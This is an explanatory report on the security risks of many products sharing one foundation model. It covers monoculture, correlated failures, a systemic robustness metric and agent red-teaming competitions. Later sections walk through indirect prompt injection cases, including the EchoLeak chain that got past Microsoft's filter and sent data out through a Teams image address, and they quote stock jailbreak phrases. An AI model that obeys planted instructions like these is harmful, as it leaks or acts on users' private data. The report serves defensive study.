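# Security risks of a single AI model integrated into many downstream applications

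## How one AI model ends up inside many products

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people use for many different tasks and products. GPT, Claude and Gemini are families of such models. Most products with an AI feature are downstream applications, which send their users' requests to a model that someone else usually built. An email assistant, a programmer's coding tool, a bank's customer-service chat and a search engine may all depend on the same model, often without their users knowing.

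Each product that uses the model gives outsiders another way to reach it and gives the model another set of private data to handle. A few large models also now write text for very many people separately, which changes the task of detecting organised deception.

### One request, step by step

In an invented example, a small software firm sells an email assistant, and a customer who runs a bakery types, "What does the flour supplier want, and can I meet him this week?"

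The model receives more than that sentence. The software firm is the application developer, the company that builds a product on the model. It has written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. The baker never sees these instructions, which tell the model to act as an email assistant, keep answers short and give no legal advice. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, a guide for developers and security staff, calls this hidden text the prompt preamble.

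The model also has no access to the baker's mailbox, so the application searches it, picks out the supplier's last three messages and pastes their full text into the request. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It lets a general model answer questions about private or recent documents, but it also gives the model text written by a third party, in this case the supplier.

The application now sends the whole bundle over the internet to an API, an interface through which one program uses another. The request may then go straight to the model provider, the company that trains the model and offers access to it. It may instead go to an inference provider, a company that runs a model on its own machines and answers requests for others. Many inference providers host open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the original maker seeing how they are used.

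A request may pass through one more company, called a router, which receives requests from applications and sends them to one of several inference providers. This lets a developer switch between models without rewriting the product. OpenRouter is a large router, and *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that it has more than five million developers, over 300 models and more than 60 providers. Researchers also use it. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares how seven models score company earnings calls, and its team accessed six of them through OpenRouter and only OpenAI's directly.

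On the provider's machines, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes an answer one token at a time. The system prompt, the baker's question and the supplier's emails arrive as one sequence. Markers show where each part begins, and the model is trained to give some parts more authority than others, but this learned behavior can fail.

The model's first output is a tool call. A tool is a function of another program that the application lets the model use, such as looking up a calendar or sending a message. The model cannot open the calendar itself, so it produces a short structured text that names the tool and the dates. The application's code then runs the lookup, adds the result to the bundle and sends everything back to the model. The second output is a written answer that the supplier wants to raise his price and that Thursday at ten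 is free, followed by a draft reply. To answer one question, the application has sent the baker's emails to the provider twice. If the developer had also allowed the assistant to send mail without asking, another tool call could have sent the supplier a message under the baker's name.

Filters may inspect the input and output text. The application may also log this text, and Google warns developers that an API can do its own logging separately.

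### What the products share and what they do not

Suppose a second firm builds a translation tool on the same model. The two products would look nothing alike to a user, but much of their underlying technology would be the same.

| Part of the system | Who controls it | Across products on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine the model's answers) | Model provider | Same, for products on the same version |
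| Safety training (the part of training that teaches the model to refuse some requests) | Model provider | Same, for products on the same version |
| Servers, account checks, rate limits | Inference provider | Same, for products that use that provider |
| Model updates | Model provider | Reach products served through an API; downloaded copies stay as they are until someone replaces them |
| System prompt | Application developer | Different |
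| Connected data, such as mailboxes or code | Application developer and user | Different |
| Tools and permissions | Application developer and user | Different |
| Filters and logs | Provider, developer or both | Partly the same |

The upper half of the table shows why a weakness in one product may turn up in others, a concern researchers call monoculture. It is also the basis of the main argument for sharing a model. Google notes that when a model runs on a provider's servers, the provider can monitor use centrally, limit how fast an account sends requests, and put a filter in front of a faulty model while working on a proper repair. The provider can't do any of this centrally for a model built into a phone or factory device.

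In practice, products built on the same model have less in common than a table suggests. Some developers fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further for their own purpose. In the form that Google describes, fine-tuning leaves most of the weights frozen and changes only the last few computations, so the product keeps most of what it inherited, including any tampering. The service also depends on the host. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, a 2026 measurement study of open-weight models on commercial hosts, found that in late 2025 listed prices stayed fairly close together, but speed, the length of text accepted, compatibility and error handling differed materially. Choosing a model by name therefore doesn't fully specify the service a developer will get.

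The lower half of the table may matter more for how much damage an attack can do. If someone manipulates the translation tool, the likely result is a bad translation. The same manipulation in the email assistant could expose or send private mail, because the developer connected the model to a mailbox. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* goes further and attributes most real-world failures to orchestration and "glue code", the ordinary software that joins a model to data and tools. RAND gives no count of incidents to support "most". Its reasoning is still sound, though limited, because the model can only output a request for an action, and the surrounding code determines whether that action is carried out.

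### Why developers share a model

Training a large model from scratch takes so much time, money and computing power that developers often start from an existing one, as Google explains. Renting a model is cheap by comparison, since providers charge by the token. *OpenAI API pricing in 2026* (Adi, 2026) lists OpenAI's standard prices in September 2026 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and $0.20 and $1.20 for the small model Luna. A request with 3,000 tokens of instructions and email and a 200-token answer would cost four cents on Astra and less than a tenth of a cent on Luna. Models that reason at length before answering cost more to use because they produce more output tokens.

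A firm can thus offer a capable product on a budget far too small to train the model behind it. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from the University of Cambridge with partners including the Bank for International Settlements and the International Monetary Fund, found that 53% of financial firms spent under $100,000 a year on AI. Firms nevertheless reported high maturity in generative AI and in agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks.

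Quality and speed are also reasons to build on an existing general model. It can summarise, translate and write code from the first day, whereas a firm training its own model would have to gather data for each task. When the provider improves the model, developers who use the API can get the improvement with little or no change to their applications. However, they depend on a system they cannot inspect.

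### How widespread and how concentrated the use is

Providers publish the volume of text that passes through their APIs, which gives a rough idea of scale. In Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Sundar Pichai put direct API use of models such as Gemini at seven billion tokens a minute. Rijo reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) that Alphabet's figure had reached nearly 32 billion by October 2026, up 40% in three months. At the request size used in the price example above, that is about ten million requests a minute. These figures don't show how many products generate the traffic, because one coding agent running all day can use as many tokens as a large group of people using a model to read their email.

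Anthropic, the maker of Claude, described its customers when it filed to sell shares to the public. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay the company at least $1 million a year and that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay it $100,000. The five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of first-half revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a failure or break-in at one of those three could reach many users of Claude.

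The best official evidence of dependence across a whole industry comes from finance, where supervisors ask firms about it. Garvey and colleagues found that 63% of the financial firms they surveyed ran internal workflows on external foundation models, as did 65% of the regulators. OpenAI supplied 76% of the firms, Google 57%, Anthropic 35% and the Chinese company DeepSeek 15%. The shares total far more than 100% because many firms use several providers. This reduces the concentration somewhat, although a firm with two providers may still rely on only one for any given product.

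The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that a third of all AI uses were third-party products, up from 17% in 2022. The three largest model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named, and the three largest cloud providers for 73% of the cloud providers. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that, in the next survey in 2026, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that matter most to the firms. That figure covers a narrower group than the earlier survey's "all AI uses", so the two percentages do not show a trend.

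凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*, gives more detail from the 2026 survey. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported for cloud services and computing power. Only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about security. The results are self-reported and come from about 100 firms. British finance is supervised more closely than most industries, so lightly regulated businesses probably don't know their suppliers any better.

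### Three risks

The first risk is manipulation, in which someone gets the model to act against the wishes of its provider, its developer or its user. Two common techniques differ in who writes the hostile text.

A jailbreak is a request a user writes to make a model break its provider's rules. Well-known early examples told the model to ignore its previous instructions or to "Do Anything Now".

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider plants in text a model later reads on a user's behalf. In the bakery example, the supplier's email could contain white text on a white background instructing the assistant to forward recent invoices to another address.

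Usage varies, and Google treats jailbreaks as one type of prompt injection. The distinction is worth keeping because the victims differ. Someone who writes a jailbreak takes part willingly, whereas the baker would only have asked about a meeting.

The second risk is data leakage. Requests to a model are often much longer than web searches and may contain whole emails or pages of source code. The baker's correspondence passed through the application, the inference provider and perhaps a router. Whoever runs any of these services could store it, leak it or, if dishonest, steal it.

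The third is misuse, where a person uses a working model for a harmful purpose such as fraud. They can attempt this through any application that passes requests to the model, and the provider may see only the developer's account, not the person making the request. Figures on the scale of rule-breaking are rare, but Fried reports that Anthropic attributed 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers who used its models against its policies or terms. Some outside experts believe that much of this was distillation, in which a customer queries a model a huge number of times to train another one, so the figure is a poor measure of crime.

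### Text for everyone and text for one person

Misuse includes influence campaigns, which are organised efforts to change what people believe or do while hiding who is behind them. Campaigns have traditionally relied on published material that many people see in the same form, such as posts, articles, advertisements and broadcasts. If a website publishes a false news story, for example, a researcher can save the page, search for copies elsewhere and look for the accounts that spread it. These traces help with attribution, which means establishing which operator ran a campaign and which sponsor backed the operator.

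A model can instead produce per-user generated content, which is text, images or speech made for one person that nobody else needs to see. For example, an operator could set up a chat service to talk voters out of supporting a candidate. The service could discuss hospital closures with a retired nurse and fuel prices with her neighbour, in different words each time, and publish nothing. An outside researcher would then have no common text to search for. The conversations would exist on the two voters' devices and in any logs that the operator, the router and the inference provider had kept.

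## When products share a model, they share its weaknesses

The email assistant and the translation tool described earlier run on the same weights. If someone finds text that gets past the model's safety training in one of them, the same text may well work in the other, and in many more products built on the model by unrelated companies. This concern is called monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of a single crop variety.

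### The argument about operating systems

The argument predates foundation models. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made it about Microsoft Windows, which then had 94% of the American consumer market. They worried most about cascade failure, in which an attack spreads from one machine to the next without further work by the attacker. Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves across a network), had recently spread this way. Their makers needed to know little about the next computer because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities.

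Backups protect against chance failures, such as a hospital generator breaking down, but an attack that can reach both a computer and its backup can exploit any flaw they share. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted society to run more than one kind of operating system, as a farmer grows more than one crop. Their publisher, a trade association, had opposed Microsoft during its antitrust case, but said the seven security specialists had reached their conclusions independently.

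Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, described two risks of widely used products. They attract more attackers, and infections spread faster among them because the next machine probably runs the same software. A shared AI model has the first problem but less of the second, because an attacker usually has to deliver the hostile text to each product separately. For example, a planted email manipulates only the assistant that reads it, unless that assistant can also send email.

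Some of the people who made the argument later had doubts about it. Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, argues in *Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security) that one system locked down by experts is far safer than two systems configured by people who know them less well. He adds that two systems provide little diversity compared with the millions of different genomes in natural populations. He also says a second system can give attackers another way in, because a network is about as secure as its weakest part. Geer wrote in ACM Queue that it was still unclear whether identical or different computers are safer, since each has advantages.

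In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) argued that a monoculture is a sensible defence if it comes with automated diversity, in which software varies each copy of a program in ways users never notice. For example, each copy can arrange its memory differently, so an attack written for one copy fails on another. Copies of a foundation model normally lack this variation because the provider serves the same weights to everyone.

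In *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) likened a foundation model to the operating system of the AI ecosystem and called a flaw in such a model a single point of failure. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* and warned that every adapted model inherits the defects of the original. They also pointed out that one model might be used in several critical functions and in the failsafes meant to protect them. If a bank uses the same model to check for fraud and to review those checks, a text that fools the first system may also fool the second.

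### The same average, a much wider spread

Sharing a model does not by itself raise the average number of products with a flaw. Suppose each of 1,000 products has a 1% chance of containing a certain kind of flaw. The expected number affected is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, whether or not the products share a model. Sharing a model does change how far the actual number is likely to fall from 10.

If N is the number of products, p the chance of a flaw in each, and ρ the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number affected is

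N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

If the flaws are independent, ρ is 0, the variance is 9.9 and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 3.1. At least one product almost certainly has the flaw, but the chance that 30 or more have it is below one in a million. If the flaw is fully shared, ρ is 1, the variance is 9,900 and the standard deviation is 99.5. There is a 99% chance that no product has the flaw and a 1% chance that all thousand do.

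Real products that share a model fall between these extremes, and even a weak correlation has a large effect. At ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 31.6, ten times what it would be if the products were independent.

If losses added up, an insurer covering all thousand products for many years would pay about the same whether their flaws were shared or independent. Shared flaws make total losses vary more, which matters when a failure everywhere at once does more harm than the same failures would separately. Customers can't switch to another product while theirs is down, and the few specialists who understand the problem get a thousand calls in a day. A shared flaw also saves attackers effort, because finding it once lets them into all thousand products, without having to find a separate flaw in each.

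The calculation assumes that p is 1% in both cases, but the sides in the operating-system debate disagree about that assumption. If a large provider's security team reduced the chance of a shared flaw to 0.1%, as Schneier's argument suggests it could, the expected number of affected products would drop from ten to one, though the standard deviation would still be 31.6. If the model's popularity attracted so many attackers that the chance rose to 5%, the expected number would be 50. No one has measured p for foundation models across real products, so we can't calculate which effect is larger.

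### Shared errors without an attacker

Products can also fail together when nobody is attacking them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can have its own staff rank the applicants or use a more accurate algorithm available to both.

Suppose the algorithm ranks Ann first, Carl second and Beth third, although Beth is better than Carl. If both firms follow the algorithm, they hire Ann and Carl. If one firm's staff had ranked Beth first, the two firms would have hired Ann and Beth. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for many ways of modelling imperfect rankings, there are levels of accuracy at which each firm does best to use the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would get better hires on average if both relied on their staff. The algorithm can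 work as designed and still leave both firms worse off, because they have given up a second opinion on the candidates.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how often different systems fail the same people. It divides the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems' failures were unrelated. A value of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. For example, if two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants, and their errors are unrelated, both would wrongly refuse the same 1%. If they in fact wrongly refuse the same 5%, the measure is 5.

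The team expected that sharing any component would raise this number. Sharing training data reliably did, but sharing a foundation model had mixed effects that depended heavily on how developers adapted the model. Linear probing, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a simple classifier on its output, produced more overlap than fine-tuning.

Products built on the same model therefore don't always make the same mistakes. But these experiments measured errors on ordinary inputs, and attackers look for unusual ones. Two products could make mostly different mistakes on ordinary inputs and still both fail on a text designed to break them.

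### Counting the attacks an attacker needs

The usual security measures don't capture shared weaknesses well. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that break a given model, and the transfer rate is how often an attack made for one model works on a second. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a measure called systemic adversarial robustness (SAR), which counts how many different attacks it takes to break a whole group of models.

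Take a group of M models and one harmful request. The attacker may change the request within fixed limits, for example by adding up to 30 tokens. For each permitted version v, let C(v) be the set of models that give an unsafe answer to it. Choose a share s of the group that the attacker wants to break. If k is the smallest number of versions for which

|C(v₁) ∪ C(v₂) ∪ … ∪ C(vₖ)| ≥ s × M

then SAR = k / M. The left-hand side counts the models that at least one version breaks. If no collection of versions can reach the chosen share, SAR is 1 by definition. A low value means that a few attacks are enough.

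Here is an invented group of four models and the only three attacks that work on them.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | – |
| Attack 2 | – | – | Breaks | Breaks |
| Attack 3 | Breaks | – | – | – |

Attacks 1 and 2 together break all four models, and no single attack does, so k is 2 and SAR for the whole group is 2/4 = 0.5. Breaking three of the four takes only attack 1, which gives an SAR of 1/4 = 0.25. If each model had its own weakness, breaking the whole group would take four attacks and SAR would be 1. An attacker can break every model in both cases, so testing the models one at a time would miss the difference.

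With M identical deployments of one model in place of the four models, any attack that breaks one deployment breaks them all. If such an attack exists, k is 1 and SAR is 1/M. For a thousand identical products, SAR is 0.001, the lowest value possible for a group of that size.

Real products differ in their system prompts, tools and filters. The same hostile sentence follows a different system prompt in each product, so the model may answer it differently. An attack that depends on a certain tool fails in products without that tool, and one product's filter may block text that another's lets through. If these differences meant that an attacker needed five attacks to cover a thousand products, SAR would rise from 0.001 to 0.005, which is still very low.

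### What happens when models learn from the same teacher

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used the measure to test whether distillation, here training one model on text written by another, gives different models the same weaknesses. This matters to a developer who chooses a less common model to avoid a monoculture, because that model may have been trained on text from a popular one.

In a first experiment, researchers trained 20 small handwritten-digit classifiers using labels from one teacher model. After this training, an attacker needed noticeably fewer attacks to fool 85% of the group, although each classifier was about as hard to fool on its own as before.

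The main experiments used two groups of open-weight language models. One had five Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and one Llama model from Meta, and the other had eight models from five developers. The team measured each group in its original state, after training on answers by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and after further training on answers by Anthropic's Claude Opus. The paper is inconsistent about the Claude version, which is 4.6 in the abstract and main results but 4.5 in the introduction and parts of the appendix.

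To estimate SAR, a program searched for a short string of text that, added to a harmful request, would break as many models in the group as possible. It set aside the models this string broke and searched for another to break the rest, continuing until no models were left or the search failed. A separate model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the mean number of attacks needed to break every model, across 100 harmful requests.

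| Group | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 answers | After Claude answers as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Eight models | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |

The total fall was 47% for the six models and 29% for the eight. Claude's answers caused most of the fall in the group of six and DeepSeek's caused most of it in the group of eight, so neither teacher was consistently worse.

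Further training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the fall. A model that gives a harmful answer to the plain request counts as broken before any attack begins, so if the models refused less often, an attacker would need fewer attacks to break the group, even without a new shared weakness. A test on ten small language models suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. After the models were trained on DeepSeek's answers, SAR for 85% of the group fell by 15.0%, while their average resistance to attack fell by only 5.3%.

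The main search also had full access to the models, including the probabilities they assign to each next token, which customers of a commercial API generally can't see in full. The team reports the same trend with a method that used only the models' written answers, but on far fewer requests. The counts are also estimates, and the true minimum could be lower, because the program picks one attack at a time and may miss a smaller set that would work just as well. For eight models, under the paper's formula, the estimate could be about three times the true number even if every search finds the best attack. If a search never broke the whole group, the team counted that request in the mean as needing one attack per model.

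These models were related but not identical, so the table doesn't directly measure the risk of running a thousand products on one model. The results are most useful as a warning about spreading products across different models, since models with different names may share many of the same weaknesses.

### Attacks on working agents

Two large public competitions tested whether attacks carry over between models that have tools and a job to do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that in the earlier one, held in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as shopping for a customer or handling medical records. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 got an agent to break its rules.

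The organisers then tested attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Attacks that had worked on the more resistant models tended to work on many others. Models from the same provider had similar weaknesses, as one would expect if they share training methods and data. Some attacks also worked across many different tasks after small changes, which more closely resembles the case of many products sharing one model.

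In a later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 participants hid instructions in emails, web pages and code that an agent would read. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Participants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

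The team reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 but worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models. A developer who switches from a weak model to a strong one therefore avoids many known attacks, while one who switches from a strong model to a weak one keeps most of the strong model's weaknesses and adds new ones.

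The same model also behaved differently across jobs. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, but Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts when the agent called tools such as email or shopping functions, 3.1% when it operated a computer screen and 2.5% when it wrote code. The most effective techniques also mostly differed between these settings. This supports the idea that tools and context raise SAR above 1/M. However, one family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so the protection is uneven.

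An attack doesn't always work twice on the same model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the model they had originally beaten, many failed, although attacks on the Claude and GPT models still worked at least half the time. The figure of 1/M assumes that a model always answers the same text in the same way, and commercial models often don't. This variation slows an attacker only a little. If an attack works half the time and each try is independent, three tries will break 87.5% of identical products without the attacker devising a new one.

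These percentages shouldn't be read as rates of real break-ins. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which is more than most criminals would know. They could also adapt a trick that had worked on one model to another, so the transfer rates may be too high. The jobs were simulated, and a real product may have filters that the organisers didn't include.

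### Does the defence of monoculture apply to security?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that shared algorithms are less harmful than many scholars believe. Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 hiring model, so the paper is partly a reply to his own earlier work. It is mostly about hiring, and some of its arguments depend on features of hiring that security lacks.

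Hedden and Raghavan answer the charge that shared algorithms shut people out with an example from hiring. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, because the number of jobs is fixed. This argument does not apply to break-ins, because their number is not fixed. An attacker who has broken into one product can use the same text on the next, and each success leaves the other products just as exposed. Hedden and Raghavan accept a similar exception for film awards, since every jury can honour the same actor.

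They also discuss the worry that a single algorithm gives applicants one big target to game. They reply that an applicant who faces many algorithms can still choose one firm and game its test. Likewise, an attacker who is after one particular bank can focus on the model that bank uses. But the reply doesn't apply to attackers who want as many victims as possible, such as spammers and many thieves, because they earn more from each trick when more products share the weakness.

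Market forces offer less protection than they do in hiring. A firm that stops using the common hiring algorithm may find good applicants whom its rivals have overlooked, so it has a reason to look for new information. A developer who chooses a rarer model also benefits somewhat, because attackers focus on it less. But a more varied market mainly protects other companies and their customers, so the developer has little reason to give anything up for it.

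Hedden and Raghavan's simulations support using ensembles, which average the scores of many algorithms. Averaging works well there because the algorithms' errors are random and tend to cancel out. But an attacker chooses an input to cause errors, and if it causes them in most of the algorithms, the average will be wrong too.

Their point about independence applies much better here. Real algorithms learn from overlapping data, yet critics tend to compare a monoculture with an ideal world in which every algorithm errs independently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the same issue about foundation models, whose training data overlap heavily and may increasingly include text by other models. The competitions and the distillation experiments also suggest that models don't fail independently. In the example of 1,000 products, the realistic alternative to one shared model might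 be a correlation of 0.1 instead of zero. Diversity would then cut the standard deviation from 99.5 to 31.6, a useful reduction but still far above the 3.1 expected with zero correlation.

Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that faults are easier to detect when outcomes depend on a single algorithm. This is a good argument in security too, because researchers who carefully test a shared model learn something about every product built on it, and the provider can then repair the model in one place. But the test covers only the model. Someone who examined the model behind the bakery's email assistant would not find out that the assistant's developer had let it send mail without asking.

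## How text from outside can redirect a model inside a product

An email assistant that can send mail without asking is harmless as long as only its owner directs it. Indirect prompt injection lets someone else direct it by planting instructions in text that the model will later read. The attacker doesn't need an account with the product or access to the model, and in the bakery example needs only the baker's email address.

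### Why a model can follow the wrong text

Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed commands into the name field of a web form, and badly written websites ran them. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text.

Language models have no equivalent separation. When the baker asks what the flour supplier wants, an attack could go like this:

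1. The application adds a supplier's email, with a planted instruction in it, to the same sequence of text as the baker's question.
2. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is, using the whole sequence. In training it saw many instructions followed by text that complied with them, so an instruction in the email makes compliance more likely.
3. The model outputs a tool call, such as a request to forward last month's invoices to a new address.
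4. The application checks the format of the request and runs it with the baker's permissions. Its code can't tell which sentence led to the request.

Providers train models to make the second step less likely to go wrong, but training can't give the guarantee that a database gets from separate channels. Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, calls the weakness a fundamental property of current language models and says such attacks can't be blocked as a class.

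A model also cannot ignore every instruction in an email, because business mail is full of requests and the baker may well say, "Do whatever the supplier needs." An honest supplier who has changed accountants and a thief could use exactly the same words to ask for an invoice to be sent to a new address.

### The first demonstrations

The term comes from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Most earlier research had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. The team built mock assistants on OpenAI models, with tools to search the web, read and send email, and store notes. It also attacked two real products, Microsoft's Bing Chat and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. The paper sorts the possible harms into six classes.

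| Class of harm | Example from the tests |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Bing Chat coaxed a user into giving a name, then offered a link with the name hidden in it |
| Fraud | Bing Chat announced a fake gift-card prize and urged the user to hurry |
| Malware | A mock email assistant forwarded the hostile text to everyone in the address book |
| Intrusion | A mock assistant fetched new orders from the attacker's server |
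| Manipulated content | Bing Chat denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize |
| Availability | Bing Chat worked through a long hidden task and often timed out before answering |

In the first test, the planted text told the model to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but didn't say how. One of the researchers played a journalist who asked about the weather. Bing Chat asked about plans for the next day, then about the journalist's work, and then whether the journalist wrote under a real name.

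Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, yet it followed the same kind of text when it came from a web page. Its filters checked what the user typed but apparently not what the model retrieved. In another test, a mock assistant saved part of the hostile text in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, which restarted the attack.

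Greshake and colleagues showed that these attacks were possible but did not measure their success rates, although they report that their planted texts often worked at the first attempt. To avoid harming strangers, they tested Bing Chat on pages stored on their own computer. The attack on GitHub Copilot was much less effective inside larger programs, where the planted comment was only a small part of the model's input.

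### How integration multiplies the routes

Suppose an assistant connects to n services, and each one can both supply text to the model and receive actions from it. Hostile text can enter through any of the n services and act on any of the other n − 1, so the number of routes between different services is

n × (n − 1)

If a model is connected to five services, such as email, calendar, files, chat and web search, there are 5 × 4 = 20 routes by which text from one service can lead the model to act in another. With ten services there are 90. An eleventh adds 20 more, ten from the new service to the old ones and ten in the other direction. A developer who tests only whether the new connection works by itself will miss all 20.

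Theft can involve one service that brings in the hostile text, a second that holds the data and a third that sends the data out. If any service can fill any of these roles, including more than one, n services allow n³ combinations, or 125 for five services and 1,000 for ten.

These are upper limits, because some services, such as a company's payroll system, rarely contain text written by strangers. But each product built on a shared model has its own set of routes. A thousand assistants connected to five services each have up to 20,000 routes in total, and the same weights process the text on all of them.

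An attacker can steal data only if the model reads untrusted text, has access to valuable data and has some way to send it out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The translation tool described earlier reads untrusted text, but it has no mailbox to steal from. Some other attacks don't require all three conditions. If the assistant controls a heating system, an attacker can make it turn the boiler on without any data being sent out.

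### From an unread email to a stolen file

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how these conditions can combine in a widely used product. Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's mail, files and chat messages. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that the security company Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and published the details in June, after Microsoft had fixed it.

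*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim's researchers got past a series of protections, starting with an ordinary email to an employee. Microsoft had a filter for hostile instructions, but it let the email through because the researchers addressed their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.

Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email. Retrieval systems often cut long documents into pieces and pick those closest in meaning to the user's question. So the researchers wrote a long email with sections that appeared to cover many workplace subjects, such as staff leave, and repeated the hostile instructions in each section. If an employee asked Copilot about any of these subjects, it might retrieve one of the sections. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, but someone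 still has to ask Copilot a question.

The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information it could see and put it into the web address of an image. A browser loads images automatically, so it would request that address and deliver the information to whoever ran the server. Microsoft had two defences. Copilot removed links to outside websites, but it recognised only some ways of writing them. The browser refused to load images from websites that weren't on an approved list, but one approved address belonged to Microsoft Teams and would fetch content from any website on request, so the researchers sent the data through it.

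Ravia argues that the central fault was letting text from outside the company direct the model to private data inside it. The email's sender had no permission to open the employee's files, but Copilot did. The model's tendency to follow instructions in the email is a weakness that other products may share, but the link filter and the list of approved websites were Microsoft's own. An attacker would need a different way to get data out of another company's assistant built on the same model.

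### What later attacks had in common

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, demonstrated 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants. They put simple instructions in the subject line of an email or calendar invitation, or in a shared document, and waited for the user to ask about mail, meetings or files. The assistant could then delete appointments, send out private emails, or open the windows and turn on the boiler in a connected home. Some attacks spread to other programs on the phone, including one in which the assistant opened Zoom and began streaming video of the user.

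Researchers reported many more Copilot flaws in 2026. The table compares three of those reports with the two cases from 2025.

| Flaw | Way in | What the attacker could reach | Way out | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini assistants, 2025 | Email, invitation or shared document | Mail, calendar, location, camera, home appliances | Browser or Zoom; none needed for appliances | Google added defences before publication |
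| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email | Anything Copilot had retrieved or stored in the conversation | Image loaded through Teams | Fixed before publication |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Link the victim clicks | Mail, calendar and company files | Image loaded through Bing | Fixed before publication |
| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Link the victim clicks, or a web page Copilot summarises | Connected mail, files and calendar; Copilot's memory | Copilot's tool for reading web pages | Fixed about eight months after the report |
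| ReLeak, December 2026 | Email | Confidential work data | Image loaded through Bing, a generated document, or program code | Three fixes between 17 September and 15 November |

SearchLeak and the main part of CoSnitch fit the definition of indirect injection only loosely. The attacker's words were in the link itself, and clicking on it submitted them to Copilot as if the victim had typed them. The model could not distinguish them from the victim's own words. *SearchLeak* (2026), by Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, also describes a filter that made dangerous content harmless only once Copilot's answer was complete. Because answers appear on the screen piece by piece, the browser had already requested the image and sent the data by then. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) points out that ordinary defences against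 suspicious links were little help because the link led to a real Microsoft website.

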